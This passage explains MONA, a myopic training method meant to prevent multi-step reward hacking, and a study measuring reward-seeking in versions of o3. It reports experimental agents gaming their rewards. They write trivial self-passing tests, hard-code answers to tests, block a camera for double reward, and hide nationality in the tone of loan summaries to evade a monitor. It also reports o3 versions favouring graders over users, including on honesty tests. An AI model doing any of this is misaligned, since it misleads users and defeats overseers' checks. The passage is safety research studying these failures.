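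He then examined a version from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In it, the system has no contact with the outside world while it thinks. Now and then, the developers stop it just before it carries out a step, such as sending an email, and judge how reasonable the step looks. That judgement changes only the thinking that led to the step. Training therefore never rewards the system for what happens after it sends an email.

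If a system happened to gain a little money or influence unnoticed, and did better at its task as a result, ordinary training would reinforce the behaviour. Byrnes accepts that this method would not, but he doubts that it would stop a system from developing long-term aims of its own. Predicting the future helps the system predict what its judges will approve of, so it may come to care about that future.

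### How MONA divides the reward

A group at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give each step the reward

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The agent is a myopic learner, like some of the robots trained on human praise, so training adjusts each step according to that step's reward alone. All the foresight in the reward comes from the overseer.

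Approval is an estimate of value, so an agent that added it up over many steps, like ordinary reward, would pace beside the goal in the corridor forever. A MONA agent would not, because it never adds up rewards from several steps. On the last square before the goal, stepping forward earns an immediate reward of 10, while turning back earns only approval of about 9.80, the discounted value of the square behind.

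A two-step example shows how MONA treats a plan whose payoff the overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward for the program is the share of its own tests that the program passes. It can write varied tests or ten copies of a trivial one. With invented figures, the rewards are:

| Tests | Approval of the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
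| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Ten copies of a trivial test | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step on the total reward, so the agent learns to write ten copies. MONA trains that step only on the overseer's approval, which is 0.5 for varied tests and 0.4 for copies, so the agent learns to write varied tests and then the best program it can. The copies would lead to a higher reward later, but MONA doesn't use that reward to train the choice of tests. To prevent the copying under ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer would have to notice it and lower the approval of the copies by more than 0.3.

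Process supervision alone doesn't have this effect. If a developer scores every step but trains on the sum of the scores, an early step still gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. MONA can use the same step scores, but it doesn't give a step credit for later rewards.

MONA does nothing to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call single-step reward hacking, because the agent still has a reason to make the current step look better than it is. They argue that people can judge one step more easily than a long plan, and that one step can do less damage, provided the developer keeps the steps small.

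### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the coding environment, which resembled the example, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote the code. A fixed copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The researchers had to tell the agent it was a bad programmer, because Gemini already solved such problems too well to improve much.

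After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating a single trivial test. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning led to higher scores than MONA on the agent's own tests, but lower scores on a separate set of good tests.

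In the loan environment, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, and a monitor penalised the agent for mentioning it in the summary. But they built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The rewarded decision received a reward of 1 and the other decision −1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

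The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher, whom the data favoured, it described her job as stable and her debts as low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it stressed how little money she had left after expenses. Such changes greatly lowered this agent's score but made no difference for the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4.

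The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried mentioning it.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, which earned 1 and ended the episode when the camera saw it. But it could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole and then push in the first as well, for a total of 2. Approval came from a program that had already worked out the intended solution. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

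| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | trivial tests, poor code | varied tests, better code |
| Loans | nearly perfect score, using nationality | about 0.4, ignoring nationality |
| Camera: intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Camera: reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |

MONA also eliminated the camera trick in an agent that used it every time at the start of training, so the method doesn't rely on the agent never discovering it. In other runs, the researchers let the agent take account of rewards a few steps ahead and used approval only for what came after. A longer look-ahead helped when the approval was inaccurate, but it made the camera trick more likely.

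These results are strong evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence about how useful MONA would be in practice. In a post about the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make the hacking easy to observe. The overseer in the grid world knew the right answer, but a human overseer often won't. In the coding task, MONA didn't reward varied tests either, because the judge ignored coverage. The MONA agent's better tests probably reflect habits Gemini already had, which MONA preserved and ordinary reinforcement learning removed.

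The coding task also had a single-step hack that MONA couldn't prevent. The agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each of its tests and returned the expected answer. A penalty on long code removed the incentive to do this.

### Approval before and after the consequences

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a step without seeing its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues removed this condition in the loan environment. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was as myopic as before, but its approval now included the payoff that had been hidden from it. It soon learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to tone.

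This rule excludes many of the step rewards that researchers use in mathematics. For example, the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues depend on whether a prover reaches the right answer, so they are only as safe as the check of the final answer.

Approval based on a forecast can also reward the agent for the eventual payoff, even if nobody has seen the outcome. Suppose the overseer asks traders in a prediction market how well each loan summary will do. Traders who notice the coded tone will correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that nationality is the reason. The overseer then approves of the summary and rewards a trick they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer an overseer who can see why a step is useful. The safest overseer approves only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent most.

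Judging an agent's actions after their outcome is known works better than approving each step if the outcome is a faithful measure that the agent can't manipulate. Otherwise it trains the agent to exploit the measure. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot became more truthful when ratings came after the purchase. It couldn't change the products, and the ratings reflected something that customers really wanted. In the loan task, however, the measured outcome itself rewarded the behaviour that the designers wanted to exclude.

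A reply in the discussion below the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah recommends showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. This would prevent many simple errors while still hiding the long-term results from the overseer.

### Good plans the overseer can't recognise

If the second row of the two-step example described an unfamiliar design that leads to a better program, instead of a set of trivial tests, the figures would be the same and MONA would still teach the agent to choose the first row. Farquhar and colleagues give the real example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They say an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

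The loss depends on how good the overseer's estimates are. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the value of the next state under optimal play, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In effect, it picks the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards, so it may improve on the expert without reaching optimal play.

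Byrnes expects the practical loss to be far larger. He imagines an AI system designing an aeroplane that proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. This may be an excellent step, but a judge who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from a thousand similar emails that would achieve nothing. Since the system optimizes only for looking good at the next check, the judge would have to pick out the useful email, which could mean redoing much of the project. A proposal to buy a document to settle an uncertainty is even harder to judge, because the system may be lying about being uncertain. Byrnes therefore doubts that such a system could do anything significant. His view assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he grants that the loss may be zero for current systems.

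Farquhar and colleagues are more optimistic, because people can often evaluate a plan they could not have produced. The agent can explain its reasons, and the overseer can spend weeks researching a single step during training. An occasional mistake also need not ruin a task. If an overseer wrongly approves of clicking a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, they can approve of going back at the next step. Still, the researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can mostly detect and fix reward hacking.

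Few experiments have measured how much performance this kind of training loses. In the loan task, the gap between 0.4 and a nearly perfect score measures only what the agent lost by ignoring nationality, which the designers wanted it to do. Heath tested learned approval in place of perfect approval in Camera Dropbox. He trained two classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

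Most of this gap probably comes from short training. The agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His overseer also learned from examples of hacking, so the result is weak evidence about an overseer who can't recognise it. Neither the loan task nor the grid world contained a good plan that the overseer would miss. Measuring the loss that Byrnes predicts would require a task with a trustworthy final score and a winning strategy that looks bad to the overseer, as some of AlphaGo's moves did.

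### What versions of o3 did when grader and user disagreed

MONA limits the plans that training rewards, but a model may also learn to pursue the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, where a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because stray text in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers.

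Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the user want the same thing, so the researchers taught models that they wanted different things. They wrote sets of realistic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which graders reward one style of programming and users prefer another. One style builds a list in a single compact expression, called a list comprehension, and the other uses a longer loop. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader favours comprehensions and the user favours loops. A second copy trained on the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

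grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap. It matters that the two parties have opposing preferences, because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might use them because it assumes users like them too. In other versions of the test, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation replaced the user.

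Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the corresponding gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. So the later versions were more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

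The same change appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing at any cost. A good score on such a test may therefore partly reflect what a model thinks the test rewards.

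The researchers checked their measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

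Feedback meant only as guidance can still affect what a model does after training. The shaping theorem covers which behaviour earns the most reward, but not how a trained model will act once it has its own beliefs about graders. For example, a developer might reward an agent for checking its sources because checking tends to lead to better answers. A reward-seeking agent that noticed this bonus could keep checking even when the user has asked for a quick reply. This could happen even if the bonus was too small, or ended too early, to change which behaviour earned the most reward in training.

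After training, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about graders. They didn't vary the kind of reward used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that guidance causes reward-seeking, or that it does so more than rewards for final results. Rewarding only correct final answers could teach a model equally well to look for what the grader rewards. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so it's also unclear how far the trend extends to models that have. MONA wouldn't necessarily prevent reward-seeking, because the overseer is a grader too, and a model trained on approval at every step has many chances to learn what the overseer likes.
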